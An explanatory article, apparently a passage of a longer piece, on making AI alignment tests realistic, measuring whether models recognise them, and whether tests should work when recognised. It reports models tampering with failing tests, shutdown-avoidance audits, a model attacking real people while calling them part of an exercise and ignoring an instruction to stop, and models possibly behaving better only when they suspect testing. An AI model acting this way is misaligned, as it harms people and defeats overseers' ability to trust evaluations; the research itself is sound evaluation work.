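
Kissane and colleagues measured both kinds with the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for the real record (50% again means guessing). In coding audits that tempted the model to tamper with a failing test, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In an audit where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the same materials left the rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and combining the two changes raised it to 19.3%. When real conversations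 were compared with each other, the judge tended to pick against those with harmful content.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that better wording made individual user messages harder to recognise as part of a test, but the audit's story and harmful subject still revealed it. Tests that use ordinary tasks are more promising. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models labelled AISI's improved coding environment a test about as often as they labelled real Claude Code sessions one.

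Real fraudsters write to the shop, so it can base the malicious complaint on one it has received and place it among forty dull ones. It can also borrow a rating scale from *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), in which a model gives separate scores for how plausible a situation is and how faithfully the environment reproduces it. The shop can then change the complaint if the plausibility score is low, or repair the tracker if the faithfulness score is low.

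### Using realism checks to repair a twin

In the simplest realism check, a model rates a single record from 0 to 10. Kissane and colleagues found that these ratings cluster at a few values and that the judge sometimes confidently labels real sessions as tests. Comparing test records with real ones in pairs gives a finer measure, but the result depends on which real records are used. If none of them contain misbehaviour, the judge can pick out the test by looking for it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids this by using 30 real sessions, 10 of which contain misbehaviour.

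People can also compare copies with the originals. For *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a set of imitation phone apps, seven people tried to pick the real app from pairs of matching screenshots. They were undecided 46.3% of the time, and when they decided, they picked the imitation in 19.0% of cases. The paper treats this as high visual fidelity. If undecided answers are split evenly between the two apps, the imitation was picked about 33% of the time, or about 28% for sequences of screens. An indistinguishable copy would be picked about 50% of the time, so these copies are good but still recognisable.

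A builder can also use the judge's objections to improve the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had already added some measures to make audits more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went further with a method they call critique refinement:

1. The auditor drafts the next message or tool response.
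2. A copy of the tested model explains what makes the draft look like a test.
3. The auditor revises it, and a copy of the tested model picks whichever version looks more real.
4. The auditor does two rounds of this on each of four drafts, and the best of the four enters the run.

This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In coding tasks, running the tested model inside its real agent program, such as Claude Code, raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%. Combining the real agent program with critique refinement worked best for all five models in that experiment.

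The refund twin's responses mostly come from programs, so nobody can refine each one during a run. The builder can instead apply the method between versions. It would run last month's ordinary tickets in the twin, pair each run with the shop's record of the same ticket, collect the judge's reasons, and fix the problems the judge identifies. It should then repeat the differential tests, because a change that makes the tracker look more natural may also make it behave less like the original.

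A critic that judges only realism can ruin the test. In the refund twin, for example, the quickest way to make a run look ordinary is to remove the malicious complaint. With GPT-5.5 as both the tested model and the critic, the score for keeping to the audit's purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 took that purpose into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

### A twin that fools only one judge

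Repeated repairs can also fit the twin to the quirks of a particular judge. Suppose a builder makes 20 versions of the twin, each of which would fool the judge 20% of the time in the long run. If it tests each version on 25 pairs and keeps the one with the highest score, that version will score about 36% on average by luck alone. On new pairs, it would average 20% again. For this reason, after selecting the most realistic of several audit branches, Ahlqvist and colleagues measured its win rate against real records they had not used in the selection.

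New records don't help if the judge relies on the wrong clues. In one experiment by Kissane and colleagues, a judge had to find one audit among many real chats, and its explanation included the fact that the audit was much longer than the rest. A builder could defeat that judge by shortening the runs without making the twin any more convincing to an agent. Models also differ in which features they classify as signs of a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to label harmful conversations as tests, more so than Gemini 3 Pro.

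Trying to reduce the tested model's own remarks of suspicion is equally risky. Kissane and colleagues tried having the auditor rewrite its message whenever the model voiced suspicion. The remarks became rarer, but the team abandoned the approach. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* warns that selecting runs this way may produce runs where the auditor fails to notice the model's awareness, rather than runs where the model is unaware.

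So the final check should use records and a judging model that the builder has never had access to. This also limits the tested model's influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of models abusing their role as critics, but they didn't study the question closely.

A higher win rate may not change the safety result. When Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate sevenfold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with tests about as often as before. But this result comes from one fairly old model, and the judge still spotted two out of three audits.

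### Should a test depend on being believed?

Some researchers work on making tests more convincing, which reduces a − b in the formula above. Others think tests must be useful even when the model recognises them, which requires knowing or reducing p₀ − p₁.

The best argument for realism is that a model can only recognize a twin if it differs from the real thing. If the twin and the shop gave the same observations with the same probabilities, even the most capable agent could only guess. Testers can get closer to this by using real material instead of imitations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* based its forecasts on real conversations, and GPT-5.2 showed signs of awareness in them at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that realism kept improving as they used more computing power, so testers may be able to keep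 up with better models by using more of it.

A twin is much harder to disguise over a long agent run than in a single reply. If each response raises the odds that the environment is a twin rather than the real shop by 5%, and the clues are independent, 100 responses multiply the odds by about 130. OpenAI also warns, according to Infobae, that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated real coding tasks from the user's first message, but neither of their methods alone got the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 above 20%.

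One reason to want tests that still work when the agent recognizes them is that nobody can confirm that an agent was fooled. It may have noticed and said nothing, so a clean result that depends on the agent believing the environment is real can be worthless without testers knowing. Real emergencies also look like tests, and an agent that is less careful whenever it suspects a simulation will sometimes do real harm. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as part of the exercise. Testers should want a model to behave the same whether or not it believes somebody is testing it, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance.

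Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. They replayed the July attack with simulated tools and added up to 16 statements to Mythos 5's notes suggesting that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, the model then usually agreed that attacking would harm a real person, but it continued attacking in every run. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A belief that nothing was real can't fully explain this behaviour.

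However, this position helps mostly with bad results. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether these models are safer or only better at recognising the test. Settling that would require some runs that the models believe are real. Tests of invariance therefore also need realism, or else records of supervised real work.

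Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this either. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that many current evaluations share this weakness, so even together they add little assurance. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic is still working on realism but plans to keep other lines of argument too.

The shop can at least repeat peralice's experiment by running the same tickets in its twin with and without a line saying that this is a test. If the agent makes far fewer wrong payments with the line, its clean runs without the line deserve less trust, because it may have suspected a test in some of those too. If the results are the same, they are harder to interpret, because the agent may behave the same whatever it believes, or it may have recognised the twin both times.
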